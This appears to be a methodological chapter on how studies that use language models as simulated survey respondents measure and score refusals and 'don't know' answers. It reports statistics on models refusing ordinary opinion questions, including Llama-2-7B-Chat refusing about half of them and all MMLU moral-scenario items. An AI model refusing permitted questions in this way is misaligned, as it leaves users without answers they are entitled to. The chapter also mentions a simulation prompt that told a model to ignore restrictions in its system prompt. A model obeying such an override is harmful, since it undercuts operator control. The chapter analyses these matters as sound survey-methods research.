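GlobalOpinionQA's prompt also begins the model's reply with "If had [sic] to select one of the options, my answer would be (". The model has to continue from the open bracket, and Durmus and colleagues record the probability of each option at that point.

This opening suppresses refusals because a model's probabilities for the next token depend on all the text before it, including text that a researcher wrote on the model's behalf. Refusals tend to begin with phrases such as "I apologize" or "As an AI", which don't fit after a sentence that introduces an option and ends with a bracket. A letter does fit there, so most of the probability that would have gone to the start of a refusal should move to the letters.

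In an invented example with two options, a model without the opening puts 0.70 on words that begin a refusal, 0.18 on A and 0.12 on B. With the opening, it might put 0.60 on A and 0.40 on B, which hides the fact that it would otherwise have declined 70% of the time. The ratio of A to B is 3 to 2 both times, so forcing the choice has the same effect here as deleting the refusals and renormalizing. Real models may not keep that ratio, because the opening also changes the question. It works like an interviewer's request for a "best guess", except that it applies to every question and not only after a "don't know".

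The model can still avoid taking a position by choosing a listed "don't know", or it can pick an option and then take it back. In one of the longer replies that Durmus and colleagues reproduce, the model chooses "somewhat satisfied" on how democracy is working, then adds that an AI assistant has no real opinion on the matter. In another, on whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, it chooses "depends on the situation" and then disclaims any moral judgment. Durmus and colleagues describe the second reply as declining to judge, but they count the option's letter as a substantive answer in their measurements, and the model gave that option 67.3% of its probability.

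Researchers can also force a choice more gently or more strictly. Ahnert and colleagues, who compared eight ways of getting survey answers from models, included one that starts the reply with a phrase such as "My answer is" and several that restrict the model's vocabulary to the valid options. These methods leave different amounts of room for a nonanswer:

| What the prompt or program does | How the model can still give a nonanswer |
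|---|---|
| Lets the model write freely | By choosing a listed nonanswer or declining in its own words |
| Asks for a single letter | The same ways, though declining in words breaks the instruction |
| Writes the start of the reply | Mainly by choosing a listed nonanswer, or by adding a disclaimer afterwards |
| Allows only the listed options | Only by choosing a listed nonanswer |

Under the strictest method, every model has a refusal rate of zero if the answer list includes no nonanswer. The program guarantees that result, so it can't be compared with a human nonresponse rate. Forcing a choice can still be reasonable when the aim is to predict how particular people voted, because the model's willingness to discuss politics doesn't matter for that purpose.

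### Reading refusals from next-token probabilities

If "Refused" is on the list, an analyst can calculate how likely the model is to choose it without generating a reply. Suppose that the substantive options are A to D and that E is "Refused". The formula that Santurkar and colleagues use for OpinionQA is:

refusal probability = e^lp(E) / [e^lp(A) + e^lp(B) + e^lp(C) + e^lp(D) + e^lp(E)]

Here lp(E) is the natural logarithm of the probability that the next token is E. Models usually output probabilities as logarithms, and raising e to the power of the logarithm recovers the probability. The formula therefore gives E's share of the total probability on all the answer letters.

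If a model assigns probabilities of 0.20 to A, 0.30 to B, 0.10 to C, 0.05 to D and 0.05 to E, the refusal option, the five letters sum to 0.70, so the refusal probability is 0.05 / 0.70 = 7.1%. The opinion distribution leaves out E and renormalizes A to D.

The formula misses refusals that begin with a word instead of one of the five letters. In this example, 0.30 of the probability is on tokens other than the letters. If 0.20 of it is on openings that lead to refusals, such as "I apologize", and the rest is on formatting and stray words, the share of nonanswers is (0.05 + 0.20) / (0.70 + 0.20) = 28%, about four times the formula's result.

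This method can also slightly overstate the refusal probability. When Santurkar and colleagues ran their tests, the companies' interfaces returned probabilities only for the most likely tokens, up to 100 of them for OpenAI's models and fewer for those of AI21 Labs. If an answer letter was missing from that list, they gave it the most probability it could have had, which is the lowest probability on the list or all the probability left over, whichever is smaller. Suppose the listed tokens sum to 0.94, the least likely of them has 0.01, A to D together have 0.80, and E, the refusal option, is missing. E then gets 0.01, and the refusal probability is 0.01 / 0.81 = 1.2%, even if the model's true probability for E is close to zero. A shorter list tends to have a higher lowest probability, so this error can be larger for models from companies that return fewer tokens.

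A refusal rate can be calculated from next-token probabilities in two ways. Santurkar and colleagues add up the probability on the refusal option across questions. *My Answer is C* takes the most probable letter as the model's answer and counts how often that letter is the refusal option. If a model puts 10% on "Refused" for every question and more on some other letter, its refusal rate is 10% by the first method and 0% by the second.

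### Comparing the first token with the written answer

To find out how much the next-token method misses, an analyst has to let the model write its answer and then read it. *My Answer is C* did this in 2024 with 414 OpinionQA questions that ask for views on public issues, leaving out those about respondents' own lives. It put each question to six models with the options in ten different orders. For each prompt, it recorded the most probable letter, with "Refused" among the candidates, and the option expressed in the written reply.

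They also varied the instruction. In the loosest version, they asked the model to select one of the listed options. In a stricter version, they asked for only a single letter, and in the strictest, they asked for a reply that started with a single letter. In a fourth version, they included an example question with the answer "C".

Llama-2-7B-Chat, the smallest of Meta's three Llama 2 chat models, had the highest refusal rate in the written replies, at 51.4%. (The paper gives the same number for this model's mismatch rate on a different test, so one of the two may be a copying error, but it also describes the refusal rate as over 50%.) Larger Llama 2 models refused less often, and the 70-billion-parameter version refused less than 10% of the time. Mistral's models generally refused less than the Llama 2 models. The newer of two versions of the same small Mistral model refused more than the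 older one, which the researchers attribute to stronger safety training.

Stricter instructions generally led to fewer refusals, and the loosest instruction produced the most refusals in every model except Llama-2-7B-Chat. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, also lowered the refusal rate. Because refusal rates depend on the prompt and settings as well as the model, a published rate means little without those details.

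The first-token choice differed from the written answer in up to 66.2% of cases for Llama-2-7B-Chat and in as few as 13.3% for the largest Llama 2 model. Refusals caused much of the disagreement, but a considerable part remained where the model did give an answer. When the prompt included an example answered "C", the largest model had C as its most probable first token about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction. Its written answers were spread more evenly, so an analyst who reads only the first token would mistake copying from the example for opinion.

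Santurkar and colleagues found lower refusal rates, down to 1–2% in some models, but they studied different models and counted only the probability given to the letter for "Refused". The 2024 rates combine choices of "Refused" with replies that decline in the model's own words, so they don't show how many refusals depended on "Refused" being listed as an option.

All six models came out in 2023, so the percentages don't show how often current chatbots decline. The problem with the method doesn't depend on the models' age, though. A program that looks only at answer letters will record an opinion even when the user would read a refusal. The researchers found an extreme case in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. Llama-2-7B-Chat's written replies refused every question in the "moral scenarios" section, yet its first-token probabilities still yielded an answer to each one.

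### Sorting the written replies

Reading thousands of replies by hand takes too long, and simple programs label them badly. *My Answer is C* tested a program that searched for a capital letter followed by a full stop. It assigned the right label to 55% of replies on average, but to only 25% of those from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model that refused most. Written refusals usually contain no such letter for the program to find.

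A language model can sort the replies, but it needs training. A small Mistral model got 35% right with no examples and 72% with four examples in its prompt. After training on 80 replies that people had labelled, it got about 96% right, and after training on 1,000 it got 99%. The test replies came from the same models and the same instruction as the training replies, so an analyst working with a newer model should label a fresh sample and recheck the accuracy.

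Even people find some replies hard to classify. One annotator labelled 2,070 replies and another reviewed the labels, using "Refused" for refusals and "nan" (short for "not a number", a common code for missing data) for replies they couldn't interpret. They chose "Refused" for a reply about whether men or women in high office are better role models, which began with a disclaimer of any personal opinions and then described what different people might think. They chose "nan" for a reply about whether being an evangelical Christian helps people get ahead, which said that the effect varies with background and community. Neither reply takes a position. The main difference is the disclaimer in the first, which is a weak reason to count one as a refusal and the other as a technical failure.

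If a reply contained a choice followed by a disclaimer, the annotators labeled it with the chosen option. For example, they labeled one reply to a question about NATO "somewhat favorable" even though it also included a statement that the model had no personal opinions. If a reply contained two options, such as "a little more positively" and "a lot more positively" for how other countries saw the United States under Joe Biden, they recorded both. These replies don't fit the survey's format, but they do express a view, and an analyst who only needs to know whether the answer was positive or negative can still use them.

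Even when a model can answer freely, its refusals can be lost when the replies are classified. In one method that Ahnert and colleagues tested, a model writes an unrestricted reply and then classifies it as one of the survey's valid options. If none of these is a nonanswer, a reply that declines to choose is still recorded as a substantive answer. The seven Pew questions in their study had five-point scales with no option for refusal. This suits their aim of simulating people who did answer, but anyone using the method to study refusals would need to add a nonanswer category to the classification step.

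### Invalid output

Some replies still can't be matched to an option or read as a refusal. Ahnert and colleagues count these as wrong only when they score predictions of individual people. When they measure how well a model matches groups, or how consistent its answers are across versions of a prompt, they instead exclude any set of results in which more than 10% of the values are invalid.

Counting invalid replies as wrong combines failures to give a valid answer with wrong predictions in one score. Suppose a model simulates 100 people, gives 88 valid answers and gets 66 of them right. Its accuracy is 66 / 100 = 66% if the 12 invalid replies count as errors and 66 / 88 = 75% if the analyst leaves them out. The lower figure is fairer for a researcher who needs an answer for every person, while the higher one better reflects what the model can predict once someone fixes the formatting. Reporting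 the invalid rate next to either figure lets readers work out the other.

The 10% rule avoids drawing conclusions from results that are mostly noise, but it can make an unreliable method look better. Invalid replies were most common with methods that read token probabilities, and the rule removes the worst cases from their averages. The consistency scores use Fleiss's kappa, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The largest models scored highest with seven of the eight methods, but with the plain first-token method they scored 0.27 and the smallest models scored 0.34. This may be because the rule left only the more reliable results from the smallest models. A comparison that uses such a rule should state how many results it removed for each method.

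### A coding scheme

Survey organizations already keep different nonanswers apart. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Profile Data Codebook*, which covers another large American panel, uses 98 for a question skipped online, 77 for "don't know" by phone and 99 for a refusal by phone. (In Pew's questionnaires, 98 means "don't know", so analysts who combine data from the two panels should rely on the labels, not the numbers.) A similar scheme works for models:

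| Code | Use it when the reply | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive answer | Picks one offered position, including a neutral one | "Somewhat favorable" |
| Chosen "don't know" | Picks an offered "don't know" or "not sure" | "F. Not sure" |
| Chosen refusal | Picks an offered "refused" or "prefer not to say" | "B. Refused" |
| Written refusal | Is readable but picks no option and takes no position | A statement that the model has no personal opinions |
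| Invalid output | Fits none of the above | A reply that breaks off, or a letter that isn't on the list |

A combined option such as "DK/Refused" needs its own code, because analysts can't separate the two answers afterwards. If a model picks an option and then disclaims it, the analyst should code the option and mark the disclaimer in a separate column. The same column can mark written refusals that amount to "I don't know" and replies that name two options, which otherwise count as invalid. Keeping the full text of every reply lets others apply different rules later.

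A study that uses next-token probabilities should record the probability of each substantive answer letter, the probability of each nonanswer letter, and the remaining probability on all other tokens. The analyst shouldn't label that remainder as refusal or invalid output without reading what the model goes on to write.

Suppose a model gives 200 replies: 150 substantive answers, 12 chosen "don't know", 8 chosen refusals, 24 written refusals and 6 invalid outputs. With the scheme above, the invalid rate is 6 / 200 = 3%, and 44 of the 194 usable replies, or 23%, are nonanswers. A program that searches only for answer letters would count the written refusals as invalid too. The invalid rate would then rise to 30 / 200 = 15%, and the nonanswer rate would fall to 20 / 170 = 12%. A 10% limit on invalid replies would exclude all of the model's results.

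## How often models say "don't know", compared with people

When Morris had OpenAI models play 1,500 survey respondents in 2025, they almost never chose "don't know", even on a question where 29% of the real respondents did. Each persona gave a real person's age, gender, race, education, income, home state, ideology and party. The models saw the same answers as the respondents, including "Don't know/not sure". These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, which came closest to the survey on Trump approval, and for the zoning question:

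| | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of Trump | 42% | 39% |
| Disapprove of Trump | 55% | 60% |
| Don't know/not sure | 3% | About 0% |
| Limit local zoning rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules unchanged | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know/not sure | 29% | 0% |

On Trump approval, only 3% of people answered "don't know", so the missing answers hardly matter. On zoning, the model never answered "don't know", and it favored "limit" over "keep" by 59% to 41%, while more people chose "keep" than "limit". Removing "don't know" from the survey doesn't explain this difference, because "keep" still leads among the people who took a side. Counting all of the undecided people as "limit" would nearly match the model's result, with a split of 57% to 43%. But Morris published only totals for this question, which don't show how the model answered for the undecided people.

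Morris chose the zoning question because the debate was too recent for the model to have learned much about it. A person who knew as little might well say "don't know", but the model's task was to imitate someone else. A gap in its training data is no evidence that a 61-year-old woman in Florida has no view on apartment buildings.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when simulated respondents do badly. Morris published the prompt, so others can check the result. But a non-exhaustive search in December 2026 found no academic replication that offered simulated respondents "don't know" and reported how many chose it.

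In the company's follow-up, *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) used GPT-5, told it to reason step by step, and added each person's voting record to the persona. They offered "Don't know/not sure" on Trump approval and on voting for Congress, but they reported the overall errors and not how often the model chose that option, so the study doesn't show whether it did so as often as people. When they also told the model what each person thought of Trump's tariffs, more individual answers matched, but some totals got worse. They suspect that the model was putting undecided people on the wrong side.

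Chapala and colleagues come close to a replication, but their simulated respondents chose from lists such as "increase", "decrease" and "no change", with no "don't know" option. They removed nonanswers from the human data, which shrank it by 0.3% to 13.7% depending on the question. This design produces a simulated sample with no nonanswers, whether or not the model would have chosen "don't know" if offered it.

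### Refusals in OpinionQA

An older comparison, from 2023, found that some models picked a nonanswer more often than people did. Santurkar and colleagues gave nine models the OpinionQA questions without a persona and averaged the probability each one assigned to "Refused". Four were base models, which had only learned to predict text from the internet. The other five had further training on human instructions or feedback, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.

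| | Type | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | | 1.5% |
| j1-grande | Base | 21.2% |
| ada | Base | 17.1% |
| davinci | Base | 13.7% |
| j1-jumbo | Base | 13.2% |
| text-ada-001 | Tuned | 16.4% |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Tuned | 13.1% |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned | 3.8% |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned | 2.0% |
| text-davinci-001 | Tuned | 1.8% |

The three text-davinci models fit the conclusion of Santurkar and colleagues that tuned models tended to refuse less and came closest to the human rate, but the other two tuned models do not. The effect of tuning also varied a lot between related models. The refusal rate fell by 12 points from davinci to text-davinci-001 and by 8 points from j1-grande to its tuned version, but by less than one point from ada to text-ada-001.

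The base models' high refusal rates, 13% to 21%, may be mostly noise and probably don't reflect any reluctance to answer. A model that can't tell the options apart and spreads its probability evenly over four positions and "Refused" has a refusal rate of 20%, or 25% if there are three positions. Every base model was near or below these rates.

Similar low averages can also describe very different behavior. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. If that option was "Refused" on one question in 50 and a substantive answer on the rest, the model's average refusal rate would be about 2%. The human average of 1.5% comes from a few people leaving each question blank. The match is therefore weak evidence that tuning taught these models when people decline to answer.

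All nine models predate GPT-4, so the table is a record of early models and not a guide to current ones.

### Declining a question and not knowing the answer

Some chat models have refused opinion questions far more often than this. In *My Answer is C*, one small Llama 2 chat model refused about half of them in its written replies. This result is compatible with Verasight's zeros because the models were answering in different roles.

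With no persona, a chat model answers as the assistant that the company trained. Companies encourage such models not to take sides on contentious subjects, so the assistant may decline to say whether it approves of Trump even though it has plenty of information about him. Its refusals should therefore depend mostly on how sensitive the question is. A model with a persona is supposed to answer as a particular voter, and voters know what they think of Trump. A realistic persona should say "don't know" mostly out of ignorance, when asked about an obscure subject such as zoning that many people have never considered.

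Models and people can both give many "don't know" answers to the same question. This happened with the questions on left–right position and claims of sexual harassment in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, which left both out of its main analysis. Some people may not know what "left" and "right" stand for, while others may consider their politics private. Neither reason applies to an assistant trained to stay neutral, so the overlap doesn't show that any model was reproducing human uncertainty.

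Prompts for simulated respondents often try to keep the assistant from interrupting the persona. In their follow-up, Morris and colleagues told the model to ignore any restrictions in its system prompt, the standing instructions given before a conversation. An instruction like this may well remove refusals, but it doesn't prompt the model to have a persona admit ignorance.

A nonanswer rate of zero can also be correct. In a December 2025 survey, Verasight asked people how often they unplug from all their digital devices, and offered "I would rather not say" as an option. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* reports that about 0% of people and 0% of simulated respondents chose it. To test whether a model can reproduce nonanswers, researchers need questions to which many people give them.

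### Why simulated respondents rarely say "don't know"

**Choosing the likeliest answer.** The most direct explanation is that a model gives each persona the answer it considers most probable, and "don't know" is seldom the most probable answer for anyone. Suppose that people fall into two equally large groups:

| | Limit the rules | Keep the rules | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | 25% | 30% |
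| Group 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% |

In this invented population, 30% of people say "don't know". A model that had learned these figures perfectly and always gave the most likely answer would never say "don't know", because it would choose "limit" for everyone in Group 1 and "keep" for everyone in Group 2.

If this explanation is right, popular substantive answers should disappear too, and they do. In the December 2025 survey, 43% of people told Verasight that it had always been easy to get the health care they needed, but none of the simulated respondents gave that answer. All of the simulated respondents called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in the job market, compared with 43% of people. A model could therefore omit a "don't know" answer given by 29% of people without having any special aversion to "don't know".

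Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), which covered 964 questions, reports that when each persona had to pick one option, the answers often concentrated on a single choice and left many options unchosen. The personas in that test had only one trait each, such as being female, which made the problem worse. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) looked at three questions that allowed several answers. Counting each option once for every model that saw it gives 128 cases, and in 66 of them none of the simulated respondents, who numbered up to 500, chose the option. On a question about recent life events, two of the five models that answered it had no simulated respondents who reported visiting an emergency room, although 22% of real respondents had visited one.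 Doudkin works for an AI company, Minds AI Labs. The study covered only substantive options, so it supports the explanation but doesn't test it on "don't know".

Morris told the model to return the answer it thought was "most likely" for the persona, which comes close to telling it to ignore less common answers. The follow-up with GPT-5 dropped that phrase but didn't report the "don't know" share, so it doesn't show whether the phrase affected how often the model said "don't know".

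Doudkin tested a similar phrase in the original prompt, which told the model to answer according to what was "typical and plausible" for someone with the persona's traits. On the question where Doudkin tried it, removing that phrase or asking the model to be one randomly drawn person didn't change the number of options that were never chosen. So changing one phrase may not be enough. None of these studies tried telling the model that "don't know" is an acceptable answer, or that many real people give it.

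Examples can also show the model how often people answer "don't know". When Morris put 50 real personas and their answers before the request, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 4 to 6 points. These figures appear to be for Trump approval, where only one or two of 50 people would have answered "don't know". The zoning question would be a much better test of whether examples help, because about 14 of the 50 would have answered "don't know".

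Morris's personas don't specify how much the person knows about politics. Yet in Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, more than half of the poorly informed Americans gave no answer on the estate tax when "don't know" was available. For a persona who knows little about politics, "don't know" would be the most likely answer to that question, so even a model that always picks the most likely answer should choose it.

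The profiles that Chapala and colleagues used include interest in politics and how often the person discusses it. Offering "don't know" to those profiles would show whether a model associates low interest with having no opinion. But extra traits may also make the answers too predictable. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 personas from respondents to the European Social Survey. The personas explained 19% of the variation in people's answers. The variation they produced in the models' answers was much larger, equal to 62% of the total variation in people's answers for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47% for GPT-5-mini. A model that treats every trait as decisive might answer "don't know" for all uninterested people and nobody else.

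On the health care question, all of Verasight's simulated respondents with incomes under $50,000 answered that care was "sometimes" easy to get, while 96% of those earning over $150,000 answered that it was "usually" easy. Among real people, 33% of the lower income group and 34% of the higher one answered "usually".

Training data may make models less likely than people to say "don't know". People with no opinion about a policy such as zoning rarely write about it, so published text contains far more arguments for and against the policy than admissions of having no view. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a researcher would have to train similar models on different collections of text. However, poll reports often give the percentage who answered "don't know", so a model could learn that many people have no opinion without learning to answer as they would.

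**Tuning towards helpful answers.** Developers reward chat models for answers that people find useful, and people may often prefer a definite reply to "I don't know". In the OpinionQA comparison, the closest available test, most of the tuned models refused less often than the base models. But the comparison measured "Refused" instead of "don't know" and used no personas, and the base models' answers may have been close to random.

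Tuning could also work indirectly by making answers less varied. Suchecki and Florès cite earlier research in which training on human feedback reduced the diversity of a model's output, but they caution that this doesn't establish why the range in their own results was narrow. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) argues that base models are better suited to simulations in which the model writes text as a person. A fair test would give a base model and its tuned version the same personas and the same "don't know" option, and would shuffle the options so that a base model with no preference between letters isn't mistaken for an uncertain one.

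The December search found no study that changed any of these five things and measured the effect on "don't know" answers from personas. Researchers have tested the wording of instructions and the way of choosing an answer, but only for substantive options. A good experiment would also include trivial changes to the question, such as a typing error, because models can change their answers for reasons unrelated to the option under study.

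### Trying to get the missing answers back

If models have learned that many people are undecided but always give the most likely answer, asking for percentages should make them give "don't know" a share. The evidence from answers other than "don't know" is encouraging. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) compared two ways of asking GPT-4o-mini 84 policy questions for each of 20 groups of Americans. The model either answered 20 times as a member of the group or estimated the group's whole distribution once. The stated distribution was closer to the survey in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. The simulated individuals' answers varied much too little, with a standard deviation 0.423 below the human one on average, while the stated distributions were slightly too wide, by 0.042.

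Doudkin found a similar improvement. When the personas estimated how likely they were to choose each option, none of the 128 cases was zero. Doudkin points out that this result is nearly automatic, because any estimate above zero counts. A persona could state 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% for four answers and still choose the first one every time.

The percentages that models state can also be too high. On a German question that allowed at most two answers, two models' estimates added up to 620% and 760%, while people's answers added up to 192%. Asking a model only "how likely is this person to say they don't know?" may give an inflated figure for the same reason. Asking for all the answers at once, with a total of 100%, avoids this particular problem.

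When models state a percentage for each answer, they may spread the percentages too evenly. Liu and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly, on questions from the World Values Survey. The average was 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for the percentages that three models stated, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the same models' next-token probabilities. A model that tends to spread its percentages evenly across all options will give some to "don't know" whether or not people are undecided.

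A model's estimate of how many people would answer "don't know" has to rise on questions that people find unfamiliar, so a realistic average isn't enough. If the estimate were 16% for both Trump approval and zoning, it would match the average of the two human rates but be 13 points off on each.

Sampling the same persona repeatedly looks less promising. Gong and colleagues made 20 requests per group and still got far too little variety. Suchecki and Florès found that differences between repeated answers amounted to 12% of the variation in people's answers that personas leave unexplained. Personas leave 81% of the total variation unexplained (1 − 0.19 = 0.81), so repetition restored only about 10% of the total (0.12 × 0.81 = 0.10).

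Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model gives "limit" a probability of 0.990, "keep" 0.009 and "don't know" 0.001. At a temperature of 1, about 1.5 of 1,500 simulated respondents would answer "don't know". At a temperature of 2, each probability is replaced by its square root and the results are rescaled to sum to one:

- limit: 0.995 / 1.121 = 88.7%
- keep: 0.095 / 1.121 = 8.5%
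- don't know: 0.032 / 1.121 = 2.8%

Raising the temperature makes "don't know" more common, but it does the same for every other unlikely answer, and the increase doesn't depend on how many people lack an opinion. An analyst could raise the temperature until the model's rate matched the survey's, but would need to know the human rate in advance and would distort the balance between the two sides of the question.

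None of these studies reports a "don't know" rate for stated percentages or repeated samples, so it is still unknown whether either method restores "don't know" answers.

### Models released in 2026

The same search found no "don't know" rate for any model released in 2026. Researchers have tested some of these models for other purposes, as Liu and colleagues did with DeepSeek-V4-Flash in their work on stated percentages and next-token probabilities. Verasight's zeros come from OpenAI models available in mid-2025, and the OpinionQA refusal rates come from models several years older. Rates for current models could differ, because these models may follow a persona more closely, have different training on refusals, or know more about zoning. Repeating the zoning question would take about 1,500 short requests per model, and both the prompt and the human results are public.

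## How benchmarks drop, rescale or keep nonanswers

Some benchmark builders remove nonanswers and rescale the remaining answers. Others keep "don't know" as one more answer, discard every question that a model refuses, or skip a question only when one of the two respondents being compared didn't answer it. Each rule changes which people or questions the score describes.

### Removing refusals and reporting them separately

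In OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues leave "Refused" out of the opinion score and report refusal rates separately, because it has no place on an ordered scale. If the scale ran from 1 for "a great deal" to 4 for "not at all" and "Refused" came next, at 5, a model that always refused would be one step away from a public that unanimously answered "not at all" and four steps away from one that answered "a great deal", although it had sided with neither. (A separate rule gives a number to neutral options at the end of the list.)

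Leaving out "Refused" also changes the divisor in the score, 1 − W/(N − 1), because N counts only the substantive options. With four substantive options and a distance W of 0.60, the score is 1 − 0.60/3 = 0.80. A program that counted "Refused" as a fifth option would divide by 4 and give 0.85.

The Wasserstein distance requires both distributions to have the same total, so the human shares need rescaling too. This changes them only slightly on a typical OpinionQA question. With 1.5% of people refusing, an answer chosen by 30% of all respondents rises to 0.30 / 0.985 = 30.5%.

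Rescaling can matter far more for a model. Suppose a model puts 0.90 on "Refused", 0.08 on A and 0.02 on B. After rescaling, its opinion distribution is 80% A and 20% B, the same as if it had never refused. The refusal rate records the 90%, but readers can't see from an average over hundreds of questions which opinion scores are based on only a tenth of the model's probability. Analysts who rescale should therefore publish the refusal probability for each question as well as the average.

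### Removing answers that the model could not give

Chapala and colleagues offer the model no nonanswer option, so for each question they remove people's "don't know", "refused", "inapplicable" and similar codes and rescale the remaining answers. They do this so that the human and simulated distributions cover the same options and one rule works for both the American National Election Studies (ANES) and the World Values Survey. They leave a version with an explicit "abstain" option for future work.

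The Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't require dropping nonanswers, because it can handle an option that people choose and the model never does. The better argument for dropping them is fairness, since a "don't know" share that the model had no way to match would limit its score. On the question with the largest share of human responses removed, 13.7% were nonanswers. If these had been kept, the total variation distance would have been at least 0.137, even for a model that reproduced everything else perfectly.

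The design also leaves little room for a refusal in the model's own words. Chapala and colleagues limited the Llama models to two tokens per reply, which is enough for the number of an option but would cut a refusal off almost immediately. Their basic method comes from *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which allowed one token for questions on ten political topics and two for the 2020 presidential vote. In its vote comparison, the real respondents split 58.88% for Joe Biden and 41.18% for Donald Trump. Those shares add up to about 100%, so the comparison leaves out people who named another candidate or nobody.

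Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, applied a similar rule to a much larger collection. They retrieved 30,571 questions from the Roper Center for Public Opinion Research, an archive of American polls, and removed the answer options they identified by hand as nonanswers. They rescaled the remaining shares to total 100% and discarded 332 questions that had fewer than two options left. They discarded another 572 because their percentages didn't add up to roughly 100. They then drew 3,000 questions at random from the remaining 29,667 and later dropped two with faulty option counts.

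They removed nonanswers to study how a model behaves when it makes a decision, not how often it declines to make one. But they kept "None of the above" and similar answers, which they regard as an active rejection of the options and not a lack of preference. This distinction is sensible, because someone who rejects every candidate on a list has expressed an opinion about the candidates.

Such a rule is hard to apply to thousands of questions from different pollsters. Their list of 17 removed labels includes "refused", "web blank" and "don't know/refused", but not "don't know" or "not sure" alone, so any question that used one of those labels would have kept it as an ordinary answer. The list also includes "not selected", which often means "no", a substantive answer, when a question asks people to tick everything that applies. If the only other option is "selected", removing "not selected"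 leaves a single option, and this may be how some of the 332 questions were lost.

Moore and colleagues calculated the entropy of people's answers to each question, rather than the distance between two distributions, and tested whether models were also more uncertain on the questions where people disagreed more. Once nonanswers are removed, this entropy reflects only disagreement among the people who answered, so "don't know" responses add nothing to people's measured uncertainty. If 57% of people say yes, 3% say no and 40% don't know, rescaling gives a split of 95% to 5%, with an entropy of 0.29 bits. A yes-or-no question that everyone answers, 95% of them with yes, has the same entropy.

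The measures for models don't always follow the same rule. One covers only the answer letters, but another, total entropy, covers every token the model might produce next, including the first word of a refusal. Reluctance to answer can therefore affect the measured uncertainty of models but not of people.

### Keeping "don't know" as an ordinary answer

Durmus and colleagues count the model's probability on GlobalOpinionQA's "Don't know" and "DK/Refused" options the same way as its probability on any other answer. They score each question as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's and people's answer distributions. This measure ignores the order of the answers, so "Don't know" needs no position on a scale, but "agree" and "agree strongly" count as no more alike than "agree" and "don't know".

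For people in country c, the share on option o is:

P(o) = n(o, c) / n(c)

Here n(o, c) is the number of people who chose the option, and n(c) is the number who "answered" the question. The formula includes all the listed options, which suggests that people's "don't know" answers count. But "answered" could mean "gave a substantive answer". Suppose that of 1,000 people, 450 agree, 300 disagree and 250 don't know. If all 1,000 count, the shares are 45%, 30% and 25%. If only the 750 who took a side count, the shares are 60%, 40% and 0%, and a model that put 25% on "don't know" would lose points even though 25% of the public gave that answer.

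Durmus and colleagues released the dataset, so users can check which version they have by looking at the human shares for "Don't know" and "DK/Refused". If those shares are zero in every country, the data exclude people's nonanswers but the score still includes the model's. The analyst should then remove those options from the model's distribution too, or restore the missing shares from the original surveys.

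If the human nonanswers are included, they can affect which countries a model appears to resemble, and comparing countries is what GlobalOpinionQA is for. Take two invented countries and a model that never answers "don't know":

| | Agree | Disagree | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Country Y | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| Model | 60% | 40% | 0% |

People who take a side split 60–40 in both countries, since 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60 in Country Y. The model's similarity to Country X is 1. For Country Y, the two sums in the Jensen–Shannon formula are 0.064 and 0.152, so the divergence is 0.108, the distance is √0.108 = 0.33, and the similarity is 0.67. The model looks much closer to Country X only because people there never say "don't know". The two publics do differ in how often they give that answer, but a reader who sees the two scores will probably think they differ in opinion.

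The treatment of nonanswers also varies within the dataset. The question about sex between unmarried adults, for example, has four options, none of which is "don't know". An average over all 2,556 questions therefore includes some where a nonanswer can affect the score and some where it can't.

### Removing whole questions

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey. The researchers put each question to each model 20 times and let it reply freely. If even one model gave no usable answer in 20 attempts, they removed the question for all ten, so that every model's main score would cover the same questions. For the remaining questions, they treated each model's most common answer as its opinion.

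The survey was testing three wordings of three of the 47 questions, so the models saw 53 items, and the rule removed eight. The models contributed very unequally to this loss:

| Model | Items with no usable answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 |
| Two DeepSeek models and three Mistral set-ups | 0 |

If the researchers had tested only the DeepSeek and Mistral models, they would have kept all 53 items. The benchmark's questions therefore depend on which models are compared, and adding one cautious model can change the scores of all the others.

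Most of the eight questions this rule removes concern controversial subjects or specific institutions, and four of them are also among the questions that people left unanswered most often. These four include the questions on left–right position and on claims of sexual harassment, which had the most human nonresponse. Both people and models answer the remaining questions more readily, so the score is less informative about agreement on sensitive subjects, which many readers most want to know about.

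The researchers also report scores for the full set, which makes it possible to estimate the effect. DeepSeek V4 scored 0.632 on all 53 items and 0.608 on the 45 that were left, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If every item counts equally (the alternative wordings actually count for less), its average on the eight removed items was about:

(53 × 0.632 − 45 × 0.608) / 8 = 0.77

DeepSeek V4 agreed with people much more on the removed questions than on the rest, so its score fell when they were removed because other models had refused them. Claude Opus 4.7's score barely changed, from 0.746 to 0.745, but its full-set score already excluded the five questions it never answered. The two models' full-set scores therefore cover different questions, which is the problem the researchers wanted to avoid.

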